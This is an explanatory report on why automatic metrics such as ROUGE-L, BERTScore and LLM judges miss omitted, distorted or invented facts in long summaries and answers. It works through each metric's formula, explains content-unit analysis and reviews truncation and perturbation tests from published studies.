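# Why automatic metrics struggle to measure information loss in long-form question answering and summarisation

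## What information loss is and how automatic metrics score a long text

Automatic evaluation uses a program to score computer-written answers, summaries or translations, so that nobody has to read every output. Researchers use the scores to decide which of two systems writes better, and developers use them to check that a change hasn't made a system worse. However, a long answer or summary can lose facts while its score barely changes. Information loss covers any facts in a source document that a reader can't get from the final text, including those lost before a language model (a program trained to predict and produce text) began to write.

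Suppose a town council publishes this notice:

> The Harrow Lane bridge closed on 3 March. Inspectors found cracks in two supports. Repairs will cost £4 million. Buses will use Mill Road. The bridge will reopen in October.

The notice contains five facts, one per sentence. A language model summarises it: "The Harrow Lane bridge closed on 3 March after inspectors found cracks in two supports. Repairs will cost £4 million, and the bridge will reopen in August." The summary omits the bus route and changes the reopening month from October to August.

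Now suppose that, to cut costs, a program shortens the notice before the model reads it and deletes the sentence about buses. A resident asks how the closure will affect travel. The model answers: "The bridge closed on 3 March and will reopen in October. Buses will follow a signed diversion, and pedestrians can still cross on foot." This answer reads as smoothly as one based on the whole notice would.

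An omission is a missing fact, such as Mill Road, which neither text mentions. A distortion is a fact that is present but wrong, like the August reopening. An invention is a claim with no basis in the source, like the one about pedestrians. Doctors who grade medical summaries use similar categories. In *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors in discharge summaries for newborns into omissions, contradictions (the chart and summary both cover an item but conflict) and unsupported assertions.

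Many papers call both distortions and inventions "hallucinations". In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI-written summaries of patients' charts. One summary described a narrowed heart valve as "severe" where the chart had "moderate". The study classifies this as a hallucination, though it is a distortion in the sense above. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark of hallucinations, divides faulty statements in summaries into insertions, substitutions and deletions, which appeared in 49%, 49% and 7% of the samples respectively. A deletion counts only if it leaves an unsupported statement behind, so a summary that just skips a fact has no error under that scheme.

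Omissions also need a different search. A checker finds distortions and inventions by going through the new text and looking for support in the source, but nothing in the new text marks the place where a fact should have been, so for omissions the checker has to go through the source instead. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had clinicians do both for 450 notes that a model wrote from transcripts of medical consultations. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of the transcript sentences. Those two percentages look closer than they are, because a transcript is much longer than a note. The counts behind them are 191 hallucinated sentences and 1,712 omitted ones, about nine to one. (Among errors serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment the ratio shrinks to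 286 against 84.)

### Loss in the input and loss in the output

In the first bridge text, the model received all five facts but left one out, which is loss in the output. In the second, the sentence about the bus route was already missing when the model began, which is loss in the input. Anyone who still has the notice can repair loss in the output by asking the same model again, but that doesn't help with loss in the input because the model never received the sentence.

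There is a formal version of this. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026), a paper on memory systems for language models, applies the data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory. Let $X$ be the original text, $Z$ any shortened version computed from it, and $A$ the answer to some later question. Then

$$I(A;Z) \le I(A;X)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Shortening a text can leave that quantity as it was, but cannot raise it.

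The inequality concerns only the text, but a language model also draws on what it learned in training. In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) give the example of a US travel guide from which a compressor has removed the sentence telling visitors to drive on the right. Asked which side cars drive on, one model still answers "the right" by default, so comparing its answers before and after compression shows no difference. A second model, given the same shortened guide, defaults to "the left". Lei and Liu call the first case silent evidence loss, because the answer stays the same even though the evidence is gone.

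The facts that summaries lose do not seem to be a random sample. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summarising discards exact values, exceptions and fine distinctions first. For example, a summary may keep the point that a cancer drug works against a family of enzymes but lose the measurements of how well it works against each. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, found a similar pattern in model-written summaries of companies' quarterly filings. Caveats, comparisons and other qualifying facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. Such a summary can lead an investor to a different decision even if every sentence in it is true.

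### How ROUGE-L and BERTScore arrive at a number

The older automatic metrics need a reference, which is a text, usually written by a person, that people have accepted as a good answer or summary. They score the text under evaluation, called the candidate, by how similar it is to the reference. Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, state the underlying assumption that the reference has the right content, so similarity to it can stand in for quality. The calculation need not include the source. If the council's own summary of the notice had left out the buses, a candidate that also left them out would not lose points for it.

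Both metrics begin by cutting each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. ROUGE-L then looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference $X$ with $|X|$ tokens and a candidate $Y$ with $|Y|$ tokens,

$$P = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(X,Y)}{|Y|}, \qquad R = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(X,Y)}{|X|}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

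Precision $P$ is the share of the candidate that belongs to the common series, and recall $R$ is the share of the reference that does. $\beta$ sets how much recall counts relative to precision. *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (2026), which uses the metric on summaries of health conversations, notes that $\beta$ is usually 1, which reduces the formula to $2PR/(P+R)$.

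If the reference is "the bridge will reopen in October" and the candidate is "the bridge will reopen in August", the two share five of their six tokens in order, so precision, recall and ROUGE-L all equal 5/6, or 0.83. The candidate "in October traffic can cross again" has the right month but shares only "in October" with the reference, so it scores 2/6, or 0.33.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) developed BERTScore partly because earlier word-matching metrics can give correct paraphrases low scores. For the reference "people like foreign cars", two such metrics, BLEU and METEOR, score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore uses embeddings to compare tokens by meaning.

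An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a neural network computes for a token. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Training tends to give similar directions to tokens that occur in similar surroundings. BERT, the network that gave the metric its name, computes the arrow afresh for each sentence, so "bank" gets one arrow beside "river" and another beside "loan". Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ point the same way:

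$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}^\top \mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Zhang and colleagues first scale every arrow to length 1, which leaves only the product $\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{b}$ to compute. With $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the tokens of the reference $x$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ for those of the candidate $\hat{x}$, the score is

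$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\, \mathbf{x}_i^\top \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j} \max_{i}\, \mathbf{x}_i^\top \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For recall, the program finds the most similar candidate token for each reference token and averages these similarities. For precision, it matches each candidate token to the reference in the same way. Papers most often report $F_1$, which combines the two.

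ROUGE-L pairs each token at most once, and a token with no partner adds nothing to the score. BERTScore matches every token to the most similar token in the other text, and several tokens may share the same match. If a candidate omits the reference statement "Buses will use Mill Road", the tokens in that statement therefore still add something to recall. How much they add depends on how similar the closest remaining tokens in the candidate are. Finding out what these matches mostly consist of requires counting them.

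BERTScore can in theory range from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues observed a narrower range in practice. To make scores easier to read, they offer a rescaled version that replaces a score $s$ with $(s-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the average score of a million randomly paired sentences. If $b$ were 0.8, a raw 0.9 would become 0.5. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of systems. Many papers report raw scores, so a BERTScore of 0.9 means little unless the reader knows what unrelated text would score. An optional weighting gives rare tokens more influence than common ones. The original tests covered machine translation and image captions, which are mostly single sentences, so a page-long answer is far longer than the texts on which the metric was tested.

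### Judges, fact checklists and measures of agreement

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade another model's text. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that takes an instruction and one or more candidate texts and returns a judgement, sometimes with an explanation. The judgement may be a score for one text, a preference between two or a ranking of several. The instruction contains the original question and may add a rubric (a list of grading criteria), a reference or both. Unlike the two formulas above, a judge can work without a reference.

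Another approach checks for individual facts instead of measuring similarity. A person or a model splits a text into atomic facts, which are short single statements that a checker can mark as present or absent. In the 2004 pyramid method, an expert marks every such fact in the candidate and in several human-written references, and the candidate earns credit only for facts it shares with them. Deutsch and Roth treat this as the gold standard for information overlap, because a candidate earns nothing for being on the right topic with the wrong information. *Facts as First Class Objects* uses a simpler measure, fact recall, which is the share of the original facts that someone can still answer questions about correctly from the summary. For the August summary of the bridge notice, that is three out of five, or 0.6.

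Researchers test an automatic metric by comparing it with human ratings, usually through a rank correlation. Suppose a person ranks four answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and a metric ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3. Spearman's coefficient uses the difference $d$ between the two ranks of each answer. For $n$ answers without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

and comes to 0.8 in this case. Kendall's coefficient compares the answers two at a time. Of the six possible pairs, person and metric order five the same way and one the opposite way, so $\tau = (5-1)/6$, or 0.67. Both coefficients run from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order).

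A metric's correlation with ratings also depends on whether researchers compare the two answer by answer or first average each over all of a system's answers. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of how to test such metrics, calls these instance-level and system-level agreement. Errors on single answers can cancel out in an average, so a metric may rank whole systems well and still be a poor guide to whether a particular answer has lost information.

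Human raters differ among themselves too, and some of their agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains that a kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. In a small check for *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI research reports, two raters compared twenty pairs of reports, with ties allowed, and gave the same label for 13. Their raw agreement was 65% and their kappa was 0.466, which implies chance agreement of about 34%.

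### Why long texts are harder to score

For a question such as "When does the bridge reopen?", a program can look for "October" in the answer. This method, called exact match, works fairly well for short answers. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes long-form question answering as replying to an open-ended question with a paragraph or more, so there is no single string to look for. Some long-form questions are factoid, with a definite answer somewhere in the paragraph. Others ask for opinion, advice or explanation, and Xian and colleagues note that even writing a suitable reference answer for these is difficult.

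The same problem applies to summaries. Lee and colleagues observe that a financial document has no single correct summary, because different summaries can select different evidence and all be plausible. Low similarity to one reference may mean that a text has lost important information, or only that its writer chose different content.

Longer texts also contain more facts. A wrong month is one token in six in the sentence about the bridge but one in several thousand in a long report, where it barely changes a score that averages over tokens. Chen and colleagues assembled texts averaging about 9,250 tokens, whereas earlier benchmarks for LLM judges averaged below 500. They add that long texts have requirements that short ones hardly have, such as consistency between sections and coverage of several subtopics.

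Researchers have proposed several reasons why automatic scores fail to track information loss. Deutsch and Roth argue that ROUGE and BERTScore mostly measure whether two texts discuss the same topic, and much less whether they contain the same information. Another reason is that metrics are judged against expert ratings, and experts disagree. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, experts who compared long research reports agreed 55.0% of the time.

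The remaining proposal is that a strong language model can write fluent, plausible prose despite gaps in its input. This happens in Lei and Liu's travel guide and in *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026), where a model rebuilds news text after a program has deleted many of its words. All three proposals could hold at once, but they call for different remedies. A better matching formula might deal with the first, but it would not help when an answer is word for word the same with and without the evidence.

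## Analysis of the formulas: what ROUGE and BERTScore match

How much a missing fact lowers the score depends on the formula, and simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate without an experiment. Suppose a reference has 200 tokens and states ten facts in 20 tokens each. The candidate copies the reference word for word but omits one fact.

For 180 of the reference tokens, the candidate contains the same token in almost the same surroundings, so their similarity is close to 1. The 20 tokens of the missing fact have no counterpart, but BERTScore still pairs each of them with the most similar token that remains. Assume that these leftover pairs have an average similarity of 0.75. Then

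$$R = \frac{180 \times 1 + 20 \times 0.75}{200} = 0.975, \qquad P = \frac{180}{180} = 1, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.975}{1.975} \approx 0.987$$

A tenth of the facts are gone and the score has dropped by little more than 0.01. Part of the reason is that the leftover pairs earn three quarters of full credit. The other part is that precision is perfect, because everything the candidate does contain is also in the reference, and combining it with recall roughly halves the remaining penalty. If a share $m$ of the reference tokens is missing and the leftover pairs have an average similarity $s$, then

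$$R = 1 - m(1-s), \qquad F_1 \approx 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,m(1-s)$$

where the approximation for $F_1$ holds as long as the loss is small. Longer texts make $m$ smaller. With 1,000 tokens and fifty facts, one missing fact is 2% of the reference and $F_1$ is about 0.997, which many papers would print as 1.00.

Changing a number lowers the scores even less. The candidate has as many tokens as the reference, and only one differs. The table gives the BERTScore results, again assuming a similarity of 0.75, alongside those for ROUGE-L with $\beta = 1$.

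| Candidate | ROUGE-L | BERTScore $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, one of ten facts missing | 0.9474 | 0.9873 |
| 1,000 tokens, one of fifty facts missing | 0.9899 | 0.9975 |
| 200 tokens, one number changed | 0.9950 | 0.9988 |
| 1,000 tokens, one number changed | 0.9990 | 0.9998 |

ROUGE-L gives no credit for near matches, so it falls about four times as far as BERTScore in each row. It still depends on the share of tokens affected and doesn't distinguish a wrong drug dose from a wrong adjective.

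For numbers, a similarity of 0.75 is probably too low. *FinNuE* (2025), a study of BERTScore on financial text, compares a sentence saying revenue increased by 4% with one saying it increased by 40%. BERTScore pairs "4" with "40" and gives them a high similarity because they share a digit, although one amount is ten times the other. The tokenizer also splits longer numbers, turning "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", none of which has the value 3.56.

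Two settings make BERTScore more sensitive to omissions. One is to report recall alone, which gives 0.975 in the 200-token example, compared with 0.987 for $F_1$. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a set of shortened texts that people had rated for how well they kept the original meaning. Recall had a correlation of 0.64 with those ratings, compared with 0.58 for $F_1$, 0.51 for ROUGE-L and 0.36 for precision. They still recommend $F_1$ for general use because it was the most reliable across their translation tests.

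The other setting optionally gives rare tokens more weight. If each token of the missing fact counted twice as much as the others, recall in the example would be 0.955. Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting clearly helped with image captions but made little difference for translation. According to their software's documentation, the weights become unreliable when computed from few references.

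### A complete paraphrase can score below a damaged copy

A candidate that states all ten facts in other words rarely has tokens with exact counterparts in the reference, so each token lowers the score slightly. If the average similarity is 0.93 in both directions, $F_1$ is 0.93, well below the 0.987 of the copy with a fact missing.

The figure of 0.93 is realistic. In *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note that three of BERTScore's developers published with their code, the average score of a large set of German-to-English machine translations is 0.9311. To fall below that, the copy would have to lose more than half of its content. With five of the ten facts gone it still scores 0.933. (Machine translations contain errors, so a careful paraphrase might average somewhat more than 0.93.)

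Zhang and colleagues found real cases where BERTScore ranked a translation much higher or lower than people did. They ranked 560 pairs of reference and machine translation from most to least similar, once by human ratings and once by BERTScore. In one pair, the reference names poor knowledge of German as an obstacle to finding work, but the translation says English. People ranked that pair 558th and BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another translation dropped one word, so that a car "still running in the driveway" became "still in the driveway". People ranked it 299th and BERTScore ranked it 49th. "In fact, several variables play a role" is a good rendering of "There are, indeed, multiple variables at play", but people ranked it 30th and BERTScore ranked it 446th. Zhang and colleagues picked these pairs because the two rankings differed so much, so the examples don't show how common the problem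 is.

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, Hanna and Bojar (2021) measured how often BERTScore scores a correct translation above a flawed one. They used German sentences that each had three English versions: a flawed machine translation, a human-edited correction of it, and an independent human translation. In the harder of their two tests, the edited version was the reference, so the flawed translation shared most of its wording with the reference, while the independent translation was correct but worded differently. Where the machine had left words out, BERTScore gave the independent translation the higher score only 46.3% of the time, slightly worse than chance. When the independent translation was the reference instead, so that neither candidate had an advantage in wording, BERTScore scored the edited version above the one with missing words 97.0% of the time.

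The missing words in these sentences can be as small as "who" or "have", so the test does not show how BERTScore treats a whole missing fact, but it does confirm that shared wording can outweigh correctness. BLEU, the older word-matching metric, did much worse on the harder test, picking the correct translation less than 13% of the time for every type of error. Hanna and Bojar suggest that BERTScore may be better suited to comparing very different systems than to comparing closely related ones or several outputs of the same system. That is a drawback for developers checking whether a small change to their system made its summaries worse, since the old and new summaries will often share much of their wording.

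### The floor under raw scores

The assumed similarity of 0.75 looks generous to a missing fact, but for the model that most people use it is too low. By default, BERTScore's software scores English text with RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT. Its documentation shows one example with both the raw $F_1$ (0.959) and the rescaled one (0.759). Solving the rescaling formula for the baseline gives

$$b = \frac{0.959 - 0.759}{1 - 0.759} \approx 0.83$$

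so two unrelated English sentences score about 0.83 on average. According to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, raw scores from this model often fall between 0.85 and 0.95. With so narrow a range, a difference of 0.01 between two systems covers about 6% of the distance from unrelated text to a perfect match.

If the tokens of the missing fact have a similarity of 0.83 to their closest matches in the copy, the 200-token example gets a BERTScore of 0.991 instead of 0.987. At that similarity, a copy missing seven of the ten facts scores 0.937, still above the average score for machine translation.

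Rescaling corrects some of this. When leftover tokens match exactly at the baseline, so that $s = b$, rescaled recall works out as

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1 - m(1-b) - b}{1-b} = 1 - m$$

and a candidate that has lost a tenth of the reference gets 0.90, as it would from a metric that counts identical words. However, the baseline comes from randomly paired sentences. The rest of a summary is on the same topic as the missing fact and should usually contain closer neighbours than a random sentence does, so in practice rescaled recall will tend to stay above 0.90.

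Rescaling also lowers the scores of paraphrases. The average for the German-to-English translations falls from 0.9311 to 0.5758, so a complete paraphrase that scored a few hundredths below the damaged copy before rescaling scores several tenths below it afterwards. Rescaling doesn't change a metric's rankings or its correlation with human ratings, so a metric that scores an incomplete summary above a complete one will still do so.

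### Text beyond the encoder's limit

With the default settings, the encoder (the neural network that computes the embeddings) doesn't receive all 1,000 tokens that the arithmetic assumed. BERT and RoBERTa were built for inputs of at most 512 tokens, two of which mark the start and end. According to the documentation, BERTScore is undefined for texts longer than 510 tokens, and the software cuts off any tokens beyond that.

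For the reference with fifty facts, facts in the second half therefore hardly affect the score. If the missing fact comes after token 510, the encoder receives identical text for the reference and the candidate, and the score is exactly 1. If it comes earlier, the text after the gap moves up by 20 tokens, so the candidate's 510 tokens end with a fact that the reference's 510 tokens do not include. Precision and recall both fall to 0.990, lower than the 0.997 calculated above. A candidate that stopped after 510 tokens would get a perfect score despite omitting nearly half of the facts.

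A user can avoid this by choosing a different encoder. The documentation recommends XLNet for longer inputs, and later versions of the software also support Longformer, LED and BigBird, which were designed for long documents. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of logical reasoning in language models, uses a newer encoder, ModernBERT, on windows of 8,192 tokens. Neighbouring windows overlap by 1,024 tokens so that text near a boundary keeps its context, and the matching then covers both complete texts.

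This removes the cut-off but not the dilution. Matching over a complete long text compares each token of a missing fact with more tokens, so its best match is usually closer. A paper that reports BERTScore on long answers therefore needs to state which encoder it used and what happened to text beyond the limit, so that readers can tell whether the score covers the whole answer or only the beginning.

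### Content units and the Pyramid Method

All of these calculations started from a near-copy of the reference, but real summaries are rarely copies. The calculations also used assumed similarities, which do not show which words the metrics match in practice. Finding out requires marking which phrases express the same fact in real summaries and their references, then counting how much of each score comes from those phrases.

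The marking scheme comes from *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004), which introduced the Pyramid Method. Nenkova and Passonneau call an atomic fact a summary content unit. Each unit is no longer than a clause, and its weight is the number of human-written summaries that include it. In one example, four people summarised news about the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie. All four mentioned that two Libyans were accused of it, so that unit's weight is 4. Three gave 1991 as the year of the indictment, so that unit's weight is 3. Stacking the units by weight produces a pyramid, with a few that everyone included at the top and many that only one writer chose at the bottom.

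A candidate's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total that any summary with the same number of units could reach. If a pyramid has two units of weight 4 and four of weight 3, the best possible total for a four-unit candidate is 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. A candidate with units of weight 4, 3, 3 and 1 totals 11 and scores 0.79. Six different selections of units reach the maximum of 14, so the method can rate different summaries as equally good, which a comparison with one reference can't do.

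However, the pyramid score has a weakness as a measure of information loss. The best total depends on how many units the candidate contains, so a summary with only one unit, of weight 4, would score a perfect 1. This mattered little for Nenkova and Passonneau's summaries, which were all about 100 words long, but it would matter for texts of unequal length.

Two annotators who independently marked the same summaries agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81, and values above 0.67 count as good). The choice of human summaries affected scores more. When the pyramid came from a single summary, a candidate's score could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on which summary was used, and Nenkova and Passonneau concluded that stable scores need at least five summaries.

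### What the matched words have in common

Deutsch and Roth (2021, first released in 2020) used these annotations to do the counting in *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality*. They point out that ROUGE and BERTScore both pair tokens of the reference with tokens of the candidate, give each pair a weight, and add up the weights. In BERTScore the weight is the cosine similarity. In ROUGE-1, the variant they studied, it is 1 for each word that the two texts share, regardless of order. One can therefore calculate what share of any score comes from a particular kind of pair.

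Their main data were summaries from the 2008 Text Analysis Conference (TAC 2008), where 58 systems summarised 48 sets of about ten documents. Each set had four human-written references, and experts had marked the content units, or individual facts, in every summary. For each summary, Deutsch and Roth calculated how much of the total weight came from pairs in which both tokens belonged to the same unit. The average was 25% for ROUGE and 15% for BERTScore. The ROUGE figure is an upper bound, because a repeated word can be paired in several ways and they chose the pairing that gave the highest share. Shared facts accounted for less than a quarter of BERTScore in 83% of the summaries, and for less than half in all of them.

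These percentages depend on the summaries as well as on the metric. If a candidate shares few facts with the reference, few pairs can come from shared facts, whatever the formula. In the 200-token example at the start of this section, 180 of the 195 points of recall weight (92%) come from facts that both texts state, yet BERTScore barely falls when a fact goes missing. So a high share of matches on facts would not by itself make a metric good at detecting omissions, and dilution is a separate problem from topic matching.

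Deutsch and Roth also sorted the matches by grammar, which needs no expert annotation. They counted matches between nouns, names, verbs and other keywords as evidence that two summaries share a topic. They counted only matches of a verb together with its subject, its object or both as evidence of shared information. If the reference is "Joey walked and Reese ran" and the candidate is "Joey walked and Reese sprinted", ROUGE matches "Joey", "walked", "and" and "Reese". Only "Joey walked" counts as shared information, because the verbs after "Reese" differ. Matches between stopwords, which are common words like "the" and "on", form a third group.

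| Share of the score (%) | Topic | Information | Stopwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, TAC 2008 | 70.6 | 2.2 | 54.6 |
| ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | 75.0 | 6.7 | 48.4 |
| BERTScore, TAC 2008 | 57.9 | 0.9 | 32.4 |
| BERTScore, CNN/DailyMail | 59.2 | 3.2 | 28.7 |

CNN/DailyMail is a collection of news articles, and its summaries came from two neural models published in 2017 and 2019. The rows don't add up to 100 because one pair can belong to several groups. For instance, "the" in "the trampoline" is both a stopword and part of a noun phrase.

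The 0.9% is a less reliable guide than the 15%, because the grammatical test is so strict that even a perfect copy would fall far short of 100%. In "Inspectors found cracks in two supports", only three of the six words are a verb, its subject or its object. Deutsch and Roth acknowledge that the test misses some information, such as the nationality in "the Turkish journalist", though they doubt that a wider definition would change the result much. The analysis also treats every match between two nouns as a topic match, but BERTScore's embeddings carry some information about a word's role in its sentence. Zhang and colleagues tested this with pairs of questions that use the same words in a different order, such as flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York. BERTScore's score for telling true paraphrases from false ones was 0.761 on ordinary question pairs and 0.685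 on these, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ROUGE-L's score fell from 0.740 to 0.536.

### Ten other metrics

Most other metrics do not pair tokens in a way that permits this analysis, so Deutsch and Roth tested ten of them indirectly. They calculated how closely each metric followed the Pyramid score, their gold standard, and how closely it followed ROUGE-1. A metric that follows ROUGE-1 much more closely than the Pyramid score probably has the same faults as ROUGE-1.

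Nine of the ten metrics fitted that description. METEOR, for example, had a correlation of 0.91 with ROUGE-1 and 0.63 with the Pyramid score. For MoverScore, which uses embeddings as BERTScore does, the figures were 0.79 and 0.61. ROUGE-1 and BERTScore each had a correlation of 0.59 with the Pyramid score. PyrEval, which tries to automate the Pyramid Method, had the lowest correlation with it, at 0.35. Deutsch and Roth describe these results as suggestive rather than direct evidence, which seems right.

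The exception was QAEval, which turns each noun phrase in the reference into a question and checks whether the candidate answers it. Its correlations were 0.59 with ROUGE-1 and 0.57 with the Pyramid score, though ROUGE-1 itself correlates slightly better with the Pyramid score. The better argument for QAEval is that 42% of its score came from shared content units, against 25% for ROUGE-1 and 15% for BERTScore. Deutsch and Roth had helped to develop QAEval and call the result preliminary. The 2020 version of their paper did not include it. All ten metrics tested there were closer to ROUGE-1 than to the Pyramid score, and they concluded that no reliable automatic measure of information existed.

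### What the analysis leaves open

The newest summaries that Deutsch and Roth examined came from a 2019 model, and nothing in their data resembles the output of a current language model, so the percentages may well be different now. But BERTScore's matching formula has not changed since then, and researchers still use it, as in *HOLogicBench*. It still gives credit for related words that belong to different facts.

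A score made up mostly of topic matches can still put systems in the right order. Deutsch and Roth showed this with a version of ROUGE that counts only noun phrases, which they say contain little or no information by their definition. When scores on the TAC 2008 summaries were averaged for each system, the correlation with human ratings was 0.79 for the noun-phrase version and 0.80 for ordinary ROUGE. For individual summaries, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.49, respectively. Apparently, the 2008 systems that covered the right topics also produced the summaries people rated highly, so a crude measure of topic was enough to rank them.

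Whether that still holds depends on how much systems differ in the topics they cover. Matching nouns will separate a system that writes about the bridge from one that writes about the council's budget, but not two systems that both write about the bridge when one gets the reopening date wrong. Strong models summarising the same document probably differ more often in such details than in topic, but neither the arithmetic nor the TAC data is enough to establish this.

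Counting facts does not fully solve the problem for long texts either. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) compared human-written and automatically generated content units with a simple baseline that splits the reference into sentences. The units were most useful for ranking short summaries and may add less for ranking systems or longer summaries.

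## Tests that damage a summary on purpose

A formula can predict how far a score will fall when a fact disappears from a near-copy, but real summaries share much less wording with their references. To test a metric on real text, researchers take a good summary, introduce an error of known kind and size, and score both versions. Nobody has to rate the two versions, because the damaged one is already known to be worse. A working metric should give it a lower score, and the score should fall further when the damage is greater. Researchers can also change the wording of a summary while keeping every fact, in which case a score that measures facts should stay the same.

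### The truncation test

He, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, ran tests of this kind on BERTScore and eleven other metrics, all from 2022 or earlier. For summarisation they used 100 news articles from CNN/DailyMail. Each article had its original reference summary, usually three sentences long, and ten more summaries that other people had written. They treated the original summary as the candidate and the other ten as references, so the two sides covered the same story in different words. The truncation test then went as follows:

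1. Score the intact summary against the ten references.
2. Delete a portion of its tokens from the end. Cutting half of "She went to work" leaves "She went".
3. Score the shortened summary against the same references.
4. Repeat with larger cuts. The metric fails if its score does not keep falling.

BERTScore's recall fell as the cuts grew, as it should, but its precision rose enough to keep $F_1$ from falling. He et al. suspect that different summaries of one article resemble each other more at the beginning than at the end. If so, cutting the end removes the tokens with the weakest matches, which raises the average for the rest.

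Suppose a summary has three sentences of equal length, whose tokens have average similarities to the reference of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.86. Its precision is 0.91. Deleting the last sentence raises precision to 0.935. If recall drops from 0.92 to 0.90, $F_1$ rises from 0.915 to 0.917, even though a third of the summary is gone. This can't happen with a near-copy of the reference, because precision starts at its maximum.

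All the metrics passed the truncation test on single sentences translated from German. The two human translations of each sentence differed by only a few tokens, so nearly every deletion removed an exact match. Long answers to the same question vary far more, so the result on news summaries is the better guide to how the metrics would handle them.

The word-matching metric ROUGE-L also failed on the news summaries, as did ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. So did several versions of BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to one text given another.

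He and colleagues recommend reporting precision, recall and $F_1$ together, or weighting $F_1$ towards recall. Recall alone can reward copying. When they submitted the entire news article as its own summary, BERTScore's recall rose from 0.266 to 0.332, while $F_1$ fell from 0.223 to 0.065. (These appear to be rescaled scores, on which unrelated text gets about 0.) So $F_1$ detects a candidate that copies everything but not one that stops early, and recall does the opposite. For summaries, they also suggest checking that the length is within the expected range.

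### Results for other kinds of damage

The metrics passed most of the 18 tests of fluency and consistency. One test that BERTScore passed replaced names with vague phrases, turning "the office in Boston" into "the office in a place". But a metric passes if its score falls at every step, however slightly. Two metrics that measure how predictable a text is to a language model passed the truncation test on Wikipedia paragraphs even though their scores barely fell. A pass therefore shows that the score moves in the right direction, but not that the change is large enough to notice in a table of results.

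UniEval scores a summary using a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about it. Text that contained no summary, only a statement that the summary was coherent, consistent and relevant, scored 0.905 overall, against 0.864 for the real summaries. ROUGE-L correctly scored this text lower than the real summaries, at 0.126 against 0.286. MAUVE, which compares whole collections of texts, fell only from 0.961 to 0.949 when ten random tokens replaced the opening of each text, but fell to 0.005 when they replaced the ending. With a different underlying network, its score fell sharply in both cases.

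He and colleagues also wrote a program that searched for harmful edits that BERTScore would not penalise. In one translation it changed seven coworkers to eight, and the score rose by 0.28%. When they tried similar substitutions on the whole set of translations, the trick did not work in general. They advise combining metrics that have different weaknesses, and not scoring a system with a metric built on the same language model as the system.

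### Deleting more, from longer texts

*Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark in which models turn scientific papers into policy briefs, applied the truncation test to a text longer than a three-sentence news summary. It removed sections from a model-written brief until 75%, 50%, 25% and finally only the title remained, and BERTScore hardly changed. Rewording a text without changing its meaning sharply lowered its ROUGE score. The deletion test used only one brief, so its result is an illustration more than a measurement.

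*A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) used many summaries but milder damage. It dropped words, swapped neighbouring words, or used BERT to fill in blanks, then checked whether each metric scored the original strictly higher. BERTScore and BARTScore did so about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ROUGE-1 scored 0% on the swaps because it ignores word order, so both versions got the same score. In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study of Indian languages, ROUGE was more sensitive to planted noise than BERTScore. That fits the arithmetic, in which ROUGE-L fell about four times as far as BERTScore.

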